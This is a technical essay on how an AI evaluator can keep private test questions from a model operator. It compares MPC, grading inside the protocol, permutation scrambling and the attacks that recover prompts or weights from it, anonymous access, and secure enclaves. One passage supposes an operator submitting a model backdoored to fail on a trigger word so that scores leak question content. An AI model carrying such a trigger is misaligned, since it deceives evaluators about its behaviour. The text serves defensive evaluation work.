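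For the MPC tests they used two Azure virtual machines, each with an Nvidia H100 chip, connected at 24 gigabits per second. They timed ten samples of 100 tokens each and took the average. The largest test put Llama2-7B through 5,153 samples from Lambada, a benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage:

| Method | Time per sample | Whole test, one sample at a time | Total traffic |
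|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference on a third party's machine | 0.053 s | 4.6 minutes | 25.5 GB |
| Confidential GPU | 0.0535 s | 4.6 minutes | 25.5 GB |
| MPC | 12.27 s | 17.6 hours | About 199,000 GB |

MPC was therefore about 230 times slower than plain inference, while the confidential GPU (an AI chip with an enclave mode) added about 1% to the running time. For BERT-base, the MPC slowdown was closer to 1,000 times, but the full 1,821-sentence test would finish in 40 minutes.

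The traffic total for Llama2-7B looks too high. It equals 38.6 GB per sample, whereas Airavata, a Hindi model of the same size, needed 15.1 GB and took nearly the same time. Gupta and colleagues reported 12.07 GB for Llama2-7B with the same protocol and slightly longer inputs. The true total may be only a third of the published one, but that would still be about 66,000 GB for a test of one-word answers.

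### From one word to a chain of reasoning

A Lambada sample asks for one word, which takes roughly one pass through the model, while a reasoning question can take thousands. For 1,000 questions with 5,000 generated tokens each, TRUCE's rate gives

$$1{,}000 \times 5{,}000 \times 12.27 \text{ s} \approx 6.1 \times 10^7 \text{ s} \approx 1.9 \text{ years}$$

and about 190 million GB of traffic. Huang and colleagues found that the volume of traffic drives the price of MPC, because cloud companies charge by the gigabyte. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, the transfers would cost nearly 10 million dollars. Extra pairs of machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce that bill.

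This rough figure could be too high or too low. It assumes that each token requires a fresh pass over a 100-token sample, but a system that caches earlier tokens would do less work per token. Newer protocols also send less data, and the traffic figure was probably too high to begin with.

On the other hand, the estimate leaves out Sigma's single-use keys, which would add another 1.3 billion GB at 255 GB per pass. The text also grows far beyond 100 tokens as the model writes. When Gupta and colleagues lengthened GPT-2's input eightfold, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, the time rose 14-fold and the traffic 19-fold. A larger model would raise all these figures.

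### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

FuseFSS, by Ma and colleagues, improves directly on Sigma. It runs inference on BERT and GPT-style models 1.24 to 1.50 times faster, with 9% to 16% less online traffic and keys 20% to 24% smaller. If the same gains held for TRUCE's test, they would cut the 1.9 years to about 1.3 at best.

BumbleBee, a hybrid from 2025, needs no dealer. Das and colleagues report that it takes 832 seconds and 5.6 GB per token on ordinary processors. It is much slower than Sigma, but its time includes all the preparation, and it requires trust in fewer parties. *From Models to Services* (2026) gives about 5 minutes per token for PUMA, which uses three servers. Das and colleagues give 164 seconds for PUMA, but that is the time for a second token, after the servers have already processed the prompt.

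They also project these costs to larger models:

| System | Parties | Published, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, without key transfer | Two and a dealer | 23–38 s, 12–19 GB | 115 s, 58 GB | 384 s, 188 GB |
| PUMA | Three servers | 164 s, 2.1 GB | 27 minutes, 21 GB | 2.6 hours, 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | Two | 832 s, 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB | 13 hours, 43 GB |

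All the figures are for one token. Sigma would also need about 1.4 terabytes of keys per pass at 70 billion parameters and 4.9 terabytes at 405 billion. The projections extend measurements on much smaller models, so only their order of magnitude is reliable. But even a large error wouldn't make a long reasoning test practical. At BumbleBee's published rate for a small model, the 5 million tokens would take 132 years on one pair of machines.

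A short test looks more feasible. If each of 1,000 questions needed a single token, the test would take about 4.4 days of online computation at Sigma's projected rate for a 405-billion-parameter model. But the keys would total 4,900 terabytes, so someone would have to generate and deliver them in batches during the test.

Das and colleagues find that the largest ordinary model run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, a record unchanged since 2024. Results for larger models depend on routing tokens to experts or encrypting only part of the computation. Das and colleagues also warn against ranking systems by their published speeds, because only 1 of the 1,891 possible pairs had comparable assumptions and workloads. In that pair, one team had reimplemented the other's system.

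MPC can be very fast when researchers design the model for it. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a competition entry that took under 10 milliseconds per prediction. The entry does most of its computation on a public input, the protein, and only simple operations on the secret drug. It still relies on a dealer and semi-honest parties. An evaluator also can't redesign the model this way, because they have to take the operator's model as it is.

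### Releasing only the score

MPC hides the inputs and intermediate values, but the parties still have to decide who receives which output. An operator that received the responses could often guess the questions from them, while an evaluator that receives them learns as much about the model as any API customer does. Gupta and colleagues treat reconstructing a model from its outputs as a separate problem that secure computation doesn't solve.

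The parties can reveal much less by grading inside the protocol. They leave the response in shares, compare it with a shared copy of the answer key, and obtain shares of the mark $z_i$ (1 or 0) for each question. Suppose the marks for three questions are 1, 0 and 1. The evaluator's shares are 40, 13 and 60, and the operator's are 25, 51 and 5. The evaluator adds its shares to get 49 (113 modulo 64), and the operator gets 17 (81 modulo 64). They combine only these totals, getting $49 + 17 = 66$, which is 2 modulo 64. They learn that the model got two questions right, but not which two.

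This works well for answers the protocol can match exactly, such as 113. Grading an essay or a long proof usually takes a second model, which the parties would also have to run under MPC. The evaluator also can't read the responses, so it can't tell a wrong answer from a refusal or a formatting error.

Even a total score can reveal something about individual questions. Someone who sees the scores of two tests that differ by one question can work out the result for that question. A malicious operator could also enter a model trained to fail unless the question contains a certain word, and the score would then suggest how many questions contain it. The leak is less than 10 bits per run, because the total for 1,000 questions has only 1,001 possible values. To limit it further, the protocol can give the score only to the evaluator, who then decides whether to publish it. *Privacy-Preserving Detection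 of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), which addresses the same problem with medical results, suggests adding differential privacy, meaning calibrated random noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, noise of about three questions would change the measured accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points.

An operator that sees only a score may reasonably ask whether the questions were sound. Rajore and colleagues propose that the evaluator first publish a cryptographic commitment to each question, which hides the question and prevents anyone from changing it later. An auditor acceptable to both sides then picks 100 commitments at random, and the evaluator opens them so the auditor can read and check the questions. If fewer than 95% of the questions were sound, the chance that all 100 would pass is at most $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The evaluator would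 also have to prove in zero knowledge that it used the committed questions in the test, and accept that the auditor has read 100 of them.

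## Cheaper methods: scrambled prompts and anonymous access

An evaluator who finds homomorphic encryption or MPC too expensive has two much cheaper options, both of which can run at close to normal speed. It can scramble the prompt, so that the operator's machines process numbers that don't look like text, or it can send readable text through an intermediary that hides who is asking. Scrambling has a poor record of keeping prompts secret, and with an intermediary the operator can still read the prompt.

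### A permutation scheme, step by step

A model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer then produces a new list, called a hidden state. STIP, one of three schemes that Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, examine, hides these lists by changing the order of the numbers. It involves a developer who owns the model, a separate company that hosts it, and a user:

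1. The developer picks a secret reordering $\pi$ and gives it to the user, along with the table of embeddings.
2. The developer reorders the rows and columns of the model's weights to match, and gives the reordered weights to the host.
3. The user looks up the embeddings $X$ of the prompt, reorders the numbers in each one, and sends the result, $X\pi$, to the host.
4. The host runs the model as usual and returns a scrambled output, which the user puts back in order.

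The output is correct because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a token's embedding is $(2, 5, 1)$ and the model multiplies it by the weights $(3, 1, 4)$, which gives $6 + 5 + 4 = 15$. If the user instead sends $(5, 1, 2)$ and the host holds the weights reordered the same way, as $(1, 4, 3)$, the sum is $5 + 4 + 6 = 15$. For a whole weight matrix $W$, this is the identity $(X\pi)(\pi^{\top}W) = XW$.

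The scheme adds almost no computation, and the host can't try every order. With 4,096 numbers per token, the number of possible orders is about 13,000 digits long.

STIP doesn't fit an ordinary API, though, because the developer is also the host, so it would know $\pi$ and could undo the scrambling. To use the scheme, an operator would have to let an independent company host its reordered weights, and not access the traffic itself.

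### Reading the prompt back

The scheme fails even with an independent host. *Hidden No More* (2025), a conference paper by the same team, presents an attack that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by guessing one token at a time.

In most language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover a prompt one token at a time. The attacker runs each token in the vocabulary through the model until one produces the first hidden state, then keeps that token and searches for the second in the same way, and so on. For a 50-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, this takes at most 6.4 million tries, compared with $128{,}000^{50}$ for a search through all possible prompts. Thomas and colleagues also used a language model to suggest likely next tokens, which cut the search to about 100 tries per token. They typically decoded a 50-token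 prompt in about two minutes.

Reordering the numbers hardly slows the attack, because the attacker can sort both lists before comparing them. The lists $(2, 5, 1)$ and $(5, 1, 2)$ both become $(1, 2, 5)$, and in practice two different tokens almost never give the same sorted list. Thomas and colleagues tested 1,000 prompts on each of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, after reordering the numbers in every hidden state and shuffling the tokens. The attack recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of the prompts without error, depending on the model and layer.

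The attacker needs the model's weights, but an operator already has them. STIP's host has the reordered weights without the embedding table, but this doesn't protect the user much. Many models reuse that table to choose output tokens, and in those cases the host holds a reordered copy of it. With other models, the host can collect embeddings from the requests it serves.

### Split inference and noise

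In split inference, the evaluator runs the model's first few layers on its own computer and sends the hidden states to the operator, which runs the rest. The operator would have to give the evaluator those first layers. The evaluator would gain almost no privacy, because Thomas and colleagues perfectly decoded at least 99.7% of prompts from hidden states in their normal order, even at layer 26.

Adding noise can obscure the hidden states, but it also makes the model perform worse. On Gemma, noise strong enough to cut the benchmark score to 5.8% of normal still left unpermuted text largely readable, scoring 0.91 on ROUGE-L, an overlap measure where 1 is a perfect match. Weaker noise combined with reordering reduced the overlap to 0.07 with no measurable loss of quality. Thomas and colleagues warned that a stronger attack might defeat this combination, and *Hidden No More* reports that its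 attack remains effective against various noise-based defences.

*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) replaces plain noise with small trained modules called adapters. These reduced the attack's accuracy by 37 to 43 percentage points, to about 51%, and added only 5.6% to 8.4% to the response time. But someone who recovers half of a question can often guess the rest. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, also rose, staying only within a factor of ten of the original, so an evaluator using the adapters would be testing a damaged model.

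Thomas and colleagues propose *Cascade* (2025), a defence that divides a prompt's tokens among several parties. It is up to 100 times faster than MPC and resists their own attack, but it lacks MPC's rigorous guarantees and depends on the parties not pooling their tokens.

### Why a huge number of permutations isn't enough

A large number of possible shuffles does not by itself make a scrambling scheme secure, though designers of these schemes often cite it. A newspaper puzzle that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, yet readers solve it by hand because the swap preserves the pattern of the letters.

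Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, exploit a similar weakness in KV-Cloak, a scheme that scrambles the keys and values a server caches for each prompt. KV-Cloak shuffles each block of tokens afresh, so a block of 16 tokens has $16!$, or about 21 trillion, possible orders. They sent a prompt that repeats a single token, which makes all 16 rows in a block identical. Shuffling then changes only the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds to one row, so there are only 16 possible results. By comparing these results, they worked out the scheme's other secrets, which KV-Cloak reuses for other people's prompts.

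They then recovered every token in the protected blocks of 3,000 real user prompts, but not the order. A language model reordered the tokens well enough to restore much of the meaning. The attack requires the attacker's prompt and the victim's to share the same secrets, so it doesn't carry over between requests if the secrets change. Yi and colleagues propose replacing the scrambling with ordinary authenticated encryption. That protects a stored cache from someone who can read the disk, but the server has to decrypt the cache before the model can use it, so an evaluator would still have to trust whoever runs the server.

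Shuffling can also expose the operator's model weights. Some fast protocols show the user shuffled hidden states so that the user's computer can do the non-linear steps without encryption. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent nearly identical inputs, matched the numbers closest in value, and solved for close approximations of the weights of two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-70m. The queries cost about a dollar. *Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) reports exact recovery of weights in simulations of individual layers, even when the server picks a new permutation for every query.

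### What a proof would have to show

The shortcut that makes these schemes fast also makes them weak. *PermLLM* (2024) is a protocol for private inference "within 3 seconds" over a long-distance connection, far faster than the MPC systems that keep every intermediate value hidden. It saves time by revealing shuffled intermediate values, which the attack by Thomas and colleagues decodes. A fast scheme may still be secure, but its speed is a reason to check what it reveals.

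A proof of secrecy has to cover everything the operator sees and every practical attack on it. Write $V(x)$ for all the data the operator receives when the evaluator sends prompt $x$. For any two prompts $x_0$ and $x_1$ of the same length, and any attack program $A$ that could finish in a realistic time, the proof should establish that

$$\left|\Pr[A(V(x_0)) = 1] - \Pr[A(V(x_1)) = 1]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

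for a negligibly small $\varepsilon$. In other words, the operator can't even tell which of two known prompts it received. This should hold when the attacker chooses both prompts and has already seen many others scrambled with the same secret. Additive secret sharing passes with $\varepsilon = 0$, and homomorphic encryption passes if learning with errors is hard. A permutation fails at once, since the attacker can sort the numbers and see which prompt they match.

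STIP and a related scheme, Centaur, came with a mathematical argument that distance correlation, a statistic that measures how strongly two sets of numbers depend on each other, is low on average for randomly permuted data. Thomas and colleagues point out that one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another and still be easier to reconstruct. The argument also treats each token separately, while their attack works because later tokens depend on earlier ones.

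Tests against particular attacks are even weaker evidence, because an operator could build a bigger attack model or think of a different attack. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) presents Talaria, a defence that cut one attack's recovery of prompt tokens from 97.56% to 1.34%. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) tests its scheme against a purpose-built attack model with about 60 million parameters. *Privacy-preserving inference on hosted models* (2026) shows how misleading such a test can be. A learned scrambling of the embeddings for Qwen3.8-27B seemed to hide tokens from a simple nearest-match decoder, but another attack recovered all 2,794 content tokens in the test. That attack required a copy of a scrambler trained by the same recipe, which any customer of such a service would have.

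### Hiding who is asking

Anonymous access hides who sent a query without changing its text. An ordinary API request identifies the evaluator by network address and account key, and hiding each requires a separate tool.

Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard defined in Thomson and Wood's *RFC 9458*, hides the evaluator's network address. The evaluator encrypts its request with the public key of a server called the gateway and sends it through another server, the relay. The relay receives the evaluator's address but can't read the request. The gateway decrypts the request and forwards it to the model without receiving the evaluator's address. It then encrypts the response and returns it through the relay, which can't read that either. As http.dev's *Oblivious HTTP* explains, the relay and the gateway must belong to separate organisations that don't cooperate, because together they could match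 addresses to requests.

Blind signatures, an idea the cryptographer David Chaum published in the early 1980s, replace the account key. They let a company sign a payment token without seeing it. In a toy version, a signature $s$ on a token $t$ is valid if $s^3 = t$ modulo 33, and only the issuer knows that it can produce signatures by raising numbers to the power 7:

1. The evaluator picks a random token, 5, and a random blinding number, 2. It computes $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which is 7 modulo 33.
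2. It pays the issuer and sends the 7. The issuer returns $7^7$, which is 28 modulo 33.
3. The evaluator divides 28 by its blinding number and gets 14, a valid signature on 5.
4. Later, over an anonymous connection, it sends the token 5 with the signature 14. The issuer checks that $14^3 = 2744$ is 5 modulo 33, and records the token as spent.

The issuer saw 7 and 28 at the sale, and 5 and 14 when the evaluator spent the token. It can't link the two pairs, because a different blinding number would have turned any other valid token into the same 7. Privacy Pass is a standard for tokens like this, which can prove permission as well as payment. A malicious issuer could still tell its customers apart by using a different signing key for each one, so evaluators should check that everyone gets the same public key.

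With both tools in place, and an outside company acting as gateway, the knowledge is divided like this:

| Party | Sees | Doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | The evaluator's address, and the time and size of each message | The prompt and response |
| Token issuer | Who paid, and for how many tokens | Which tokens they received |
| Gateway | The prompt, response and token | Who sent them |
| Operator | The prompt, response and the gateway company's account | Who sent them |

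The relay would have to collude with the gateway or the operator to link an address to a prompt. The issuer can't trace a token even if it cooperates with the gateway, but if one customer buys 1,000 tokens on Monday morning and somebody spends 1,000 that afternoon, the issuer can guess from the timing who spent them.

### Services that offer it

Several projects now sell or propose unlinkable access to commercial models. The Open Anonymity Project, which Ken Liu and Erik Chi describe in Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, combines blind signatures with proxies that forward prompts. LLM-Tor sells blind-signed credits that users spend over Tor, which routes traffic through several relays. *ProxyGPT* (2024) sends prompts through volunteers' browsers. *ZK API Usage Credits* proposes letting a user deposit, say, 100 dollars in digital currency and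 make 500 model calls that the provider can't link to the depositor or to each other.

OpenGradient's *private inference* describes a service that runs the gateway inside a secure enclave, so the gateway company can't read the traffic either. The documentation's example is a request to OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI would still receive that prompt in plaintext, as it would with any of these services.

Tinfoil (2025), which sells a competing kind of private AI service, argues that Oblivious HTTP is often the wrong tool for AI privacy because it separates identity from requests but leaves the content exposed. This criticism is correct for a private test set, since the operator can still store every question.

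Using a proxy may leave an evaluator with less protection than querying the operator directly. Operators grant zero data retention to particular customers, so queries sent through a proxy fall under whatever terms the proxy company has negotiated. Unless the proxy runs in an enclave, the proxy company can also log the test.

### Recognising a test by its questions

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, measured how often a provider could identify people from their prompts alone. They converted each conversation into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and matched anonymous conversations with older ones from known users. With a matching threshold that falsely matched no more than 10% of unknown users, the attack correctly identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of coding-assistant users and up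 to 10% of ordinary chat users. The coding result comes from only about 30 known users. Software that rewrote the prompts to disguise their style barely helped.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had more success with agents. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, they found up to 68% of the true matches for pseudonymous online profiles (recall), and 90% of their guesses were correct (precision).

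A benchmark is probably easier to spot than a person. A thousand self-contained questions in the same format, arriving within a few hours, look like a test no matter who sends them. Pham and colleagues could also group anonymous conversations by author much better than chance without knowing any names, which is all an operator needs to collect test questions. If the evaluator once ran the same questions through its own account, a simple text search would identify the evaluator. Spreading the test over several weeks and services would help, but it would slow the evaluation.

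### What anonymity is good for

If anonymous access keeps an operator from telling which account belongs to an evaluator, the operator can't give that account a better model or stricter safeguards unless it recognises the questions.

The evaluator can also check for special treatment by randomly dividing a private test set and sending, say, 1,000 questions through its known account and another 1,000 anonymously. If the model answers about 80% correctly, chance alone will rarely make the two scores differ by more than 3.5 percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that the operator serves the two accounts differently, although the evaluator should first make sure that the proxy doesn't add its own instructions or change the settings.

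Anonymous access conflicts with the identity checks that operators use to control who can use powerful models. Pham and colleagues note that providers often require users to register with their real identities before they get full functionality, so an anonymous evaluator may not be able to use the model it most wants to test. An operator could check identities once and then issue blind-signed tokens as proof. It would have to give the same kind of token to all verified customers, because tokens given only to outside testers would reveal which queries were tests.

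### Decoys and fresh questions

An evaluator can also try to make the operator's log less useful by hiding the real questions among decoys. With nine decoys for every real question, the operator can't tell which tenth of the log counts towards the score, but it can still train on the whole log, which includes every real question. Decoys therefore protect better against special treatment than against contamination, and in this example they make the test ten times as expensive.

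Freshly generated questions work better where they are possible. Truong and colleagues describe benchmarks that create new questions and answers from templates for each run, so a log of one run doesn't contain the next run's questions. A template might ask for the total number of eggs in $a$ boxes of $b$ with $c$ left over. One run uses 9, 12 and 5, with the answer 113, and the next uses 8, 14 and 3, with the answer 115. A model that has memorised the first question gains nothing on the second. The contaminated models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment similarly lost their advantage when the numbers changed.

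The log still reveals the template, and an operator can use it to generate thousands of practice questions. Templates also work much better for arithmetic, logic puzzles and some programming tasks than for questions that an expert spent days writing, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to protect.

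## How a secure enclave keeps the operator out

A model can answer a question at normal speed only if the question is decrypted somewhere. A secure enclave decrypts it inside a processor, where the machine's owner can't read it. The operator still owns the machine and carries the traffic, but it can copy only ciphertext. This protection fails if the software inside the enclave passes the question on, so an evaluator has to check the software as well as the hardware.

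On servers, the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the program that manages the virtual machines, can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that block that access.

### From a secret in the chip to a released prompt

Suppose an evaluator wants to send an enclave the mathematics problem whose answer is 113. Trask and colleagues describe the steps in general, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on an AI service for private messages, gives the details for AMD chips:

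1. During manufacture, the chip maker burns a secret number into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the chip generates a fresh key and encrypts everything the machine holds in memory. No software can read this key, and the chip destroys it when the machine stops.
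3. The chip measures the first software to load, which means that it computes a hash of it. Each layer of software then measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the program that runs the model.
4. The evaluator sends a random number, called a nonce. The enclave creates a key pair for the connection, and the chip signs a report that covers the measurements, the nonce and the new public key.
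5. The evaluator's program checks the report. If every check succeeds, it opens an encrypted connection with the new key and sends the problem.

In symbols, the report is roughly

$$R = \text{Sign}_k\big(m,\ v,\ H(p, n)\big)$$

where $k$ is the chip's signing key, $m$ the measurements, $v$ the versions of the chip's own firmware, $p$ the public key for the connection and $n$ the nonce.

Each part of the report prevents a specific attack. If the report left out $p$, the operator could obtain a genuine report from an honest enclave and show it to the evaluator, while a different server handled the connection and logged everything. If it left out $n$, the operator could reuse an old report from an enclave whose connection key had since leaked. The version numbers let the evaluator reject chips with known flaws. On AMD chips, the signing key depends on the firmware versions, so a chip with outdated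 firmware can't pass as an updated one.

The operator might also try to tamper with the encrypted memory. AMD's encryption depends on the physical address of each block, so a block copied to another address doesn't decrypt properly. The processor also keeps a table of which memory belongs to each virtual machine, and this stops the hypervisor from swapping in old or altered contents.

### From one processor to eight GPUs

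Large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. Nvidia has built a confidential mode into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. Software in the virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values from Nvidia. In Meta's system, the virtual machine shuts down if they don't match. If they do match, the main processor and the GPU agree on a key and encrypt the data that passes between them. The GPU also disables debugging ports and performance counters that could reveal what it is processing.

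A hardware firewall keeps the host from reading the GPU's memory, which is not encrypted. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, which makes the wiring between them hard to tap.

A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. On Hopper GPUs, the H100 generation, NVLink traffic is unencrypted. Yin and Wang (2026) explain in *The Serialized Bridge* that Hopper systems instead assign a whole group of connected GPUs to one customer and treat the links between them as private. Someone with physical access might still intercept the traffic, although Meta notes in its white paper that nobody sells equipment for this.

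The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt NVLink traffic and lets the host divide an eight-GPU server into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang tested this on Nvidia's B300 and found a gap in the attestation. The host runs the software that sets up the connections between GPUs, and a customer such as the evaluator can't verify which version is running or how it has routed the traffic. Encrypted links should still make misrouted data unreadable.

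One eight-GPU server can hold a model with two trillion parameters. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested B200 GPUs with 183 GB of usable memory each, or about 1,460 GB for all eight. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 1,000 GB, which leaves room for its working data. Larger models, or the same model at higher precision, would need several servers. Neither team measured confidential traffic between servers, and Asad and Grunseid expect it to be harder to make fast.

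### Speed on current GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with the confidential features on and off. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. The calculations ran at full speed, and the losses came from communication.

Part of the loss comes from sending commands to the GPU over an encrypted channel, where each command takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a simulated model that needed about 181 commands per token step, this made each step 2.41 times as long. When the software bundled all the commands into one, the step took only 4% longer than without protection. The rest of the loss comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and software tuning removes less of it. Eight GPUs lost more than four because of this encryption, so an operator should use no more GPUs than the model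 needs.

Badly configured software lost 30% to 40% of its performance. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13% to 27% on B300 GPUs and traced them to the same bottleneck, data transfer between the virtual machine and the GPU. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the loss on one workload. Most of their figures come from single runs, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad pattern.

An evaluator's test that takes ten hours on an ordinary server would take about 20 minutes longer with a good configuration (a 3% loss) and nearly four hours longer with a bad one (a 27% loss).

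### Why a genuine enclave can still log prompts

Attestation identifies the software in an enclave, but it doesn't establish that the software is harmless. The chip will also sign the measurement of a program that copies every prompt to the operator's database, so someone has to read the program and confirm that it can't leak prompts.

Data could leave an enclave in several ways, and each has to be checked. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins over SSH, a standard tool for administering servers. An administrator could log in after the evaluator has approved the report and change the code. The operating system therefore has to leave out remote login. The applications must also be unable to send data anywhere except back to the evaluator.

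Operators need some logs and crash reports to keep a service running, even though these worry evaluators. Meta's enclaves release a log message only if it matches a list of approved patterns. The list is part of the measured software, so engineers can't loosen it without changing the measurement. Crash reports leave out parts of memory that might contain user data. The system also exports figures such as processor use and GPU temperature, which contain no text but can still leak information through side channels.

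Apple goes further with Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Its machines have no general-purpose logging, only a fixed set of audited records. They can write to disk, but the disk's encryption keys change at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

An operator may want to keep its inference code secret. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design avoids much of this problem by making the enclave program a generic loader. It receives the weights and architecture as encrypted data and runs whatever model they describe, so the program can be public while the model stays secret. The same loader can run many models, so reviewers don't have to start again with each release. If an operator still wants to hide some of its code, Trask and colleagues propose that the enclave restrict the hidden part to approved functions that have no network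 access.

### Matching the source code to the running program

Reading the source code isn't enough either, because the operator could add a logging function when it compiles the program. A reproducible build rules this out, because the evaluator, or anyone it trusts, can compile the published source and get exactly the same file, and therefore the same measurement, as the one in the chip's report. Even one independent builder who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

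Every step of the build has to be reproducible, including packaging the finished program into an enclave image. This is difficult because even a timestamp or a random number in the output changes the hash. Google's Confidential Space, the enclave environment that the 2026 Gemini pilot used, has open source code, but outsiders can't reproduce its individual builds because the process requires private signing keys. When a build isn't reproducible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, though this takes much more skill and gives less certainty.

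Services that change their software every week need a further safeguard, because an operator could show reviewers a clean version and run a different one for a particular customer. To prevent this, some services record the hash of every version in a public log, and the customer's device won't send data to a machine whose software isn't listed. The operator can still release a version that logs prompts, but doing so leaves a permanent public record of that version.

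A public log of software hashes makes cheating discoverable, but possibly only after a request has been sent. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of adding its hash to the log, so a device may send a request to software that no outsider has examined. Phone owners can't do much about this, but an evaluator can ask for one particular version, have someone review it before the test, and reject every other measurement.

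### Whom the evaluator trusts instead

An enclave moves the evaluator's trust from the operator to the chip maker, the host of the machines and whoever reviews the code. The chip maker must keep its certification keys safe and must not have built a way to extract the secrets. It also writes the lowest layers of firmware, which are closed and impossible for outsiders to rebuild. But Trask and colleagues point out that this firmware is the same for all customers, so an operator can't install a special version to target one evaluator.

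The host physically controls the machines. It can switch them off and see when messages arrive and how large they are. Trask and colleagues argue that the host would have to collude with the chip maker to read the messages. The argument is strong when the two are separate companies with a lot to lose. It is weaker if the operator also runs the cloud and designs the security chips, as Google can with a Gemini model, because the evaluator then relies on the company it wants to keep out to vouch for the hardware.

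The guarantee depends on someone reviewing the enclave's code, because a mistake in any layer, from the operating system to the software that runs the model, can leak prompts even from a genuine enclave. Smaller programs are easier to review, so all these systems try to keep the trusted computing base small.

Homomorphic encryption gives a stronger guarantee than an enclave because the operator's machines never hold the question in readable form. An enclave holds the question in plaintext inside a chip in the operator's or the host's building, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such chips. But an enclave lets the evaluator test a full-size model at nearly normal speed.

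### Private services from Apple, Google and Meta

Three large companies already run AI services of this kind for consumers. The table compares them with a design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic have proposed. The description of Google's system comes from the company's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

| System | What outsiders can examine | Who checks the machine before it receives data |
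|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Every production binary and some source code | The user's device, against a public log |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Hashes of the binaries; auditors saw code and binaries | Google's servers, against internal reference values |
| Meta's Private Processing | Binaries, for eligible researchers | The user's device, against AMD's root key and a log held by Cloudflare |
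| Pattern Labs and Anthropic design | All enclave source code, if the operator chooses the open-source form | The user, if the operator supports it |

Apple set five requirements for Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and they are a useful standard for judging the others:

1. Stateless computation: the service uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards, not even for debugging.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits protect the data, and parts of the system outside those limits, such as load balancers, never hold the keys.
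3. No privileged runtime access: staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
4. Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one user's requests without attacking the whole system.
5. Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that it is the software in use.

The fourth requirement matters especially to an evaluator, because an operator that recognised the evaluator's traffic could send the test to one doctored machine. Apple hides the sender with a third-party relay and blind-signed tokens. The device also encrypts each request for only a few machines, so a single compromised machine could read only a small share of the traffic.

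Researchers can run a version of Apple's software on their own Macs. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the published source code, including the program that filters outgoing logs. But Apple originally designed the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres, so users had no independent hardware maker to rely on.

That changed in June 2026, when Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Attestation for any component that could leak user data if compromised now depends on at least two separate vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware in use, to make it harder to slip in a tampered server. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Apple and Google made the host software open source so that outsiders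 could inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

Google's own service is the hardest for an outsider to check. It runs Gemini models on Google's TPU chips, with AMD enclaves for the surrounding services. Google's servers attest to each other, and a server that passes receives a secret key. The user's device checks only that the server holds this key, so it relies on Google's internal verification. In November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for private inference, argues that Google's assurances are difficult to verify because the code is closed and no binary is available.

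Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. The firm spent 100 person-days on the programme and examined the overall architecture, the encrypted channels and the TPU platform (NCC Group, 2025). The review excluded the AMD-based computing platform, although part of the guarantee depends on it. An audit like this gives an evaluator good evidence about the design, but it doesn't let them confirm that today's servers match what the auditors saw.

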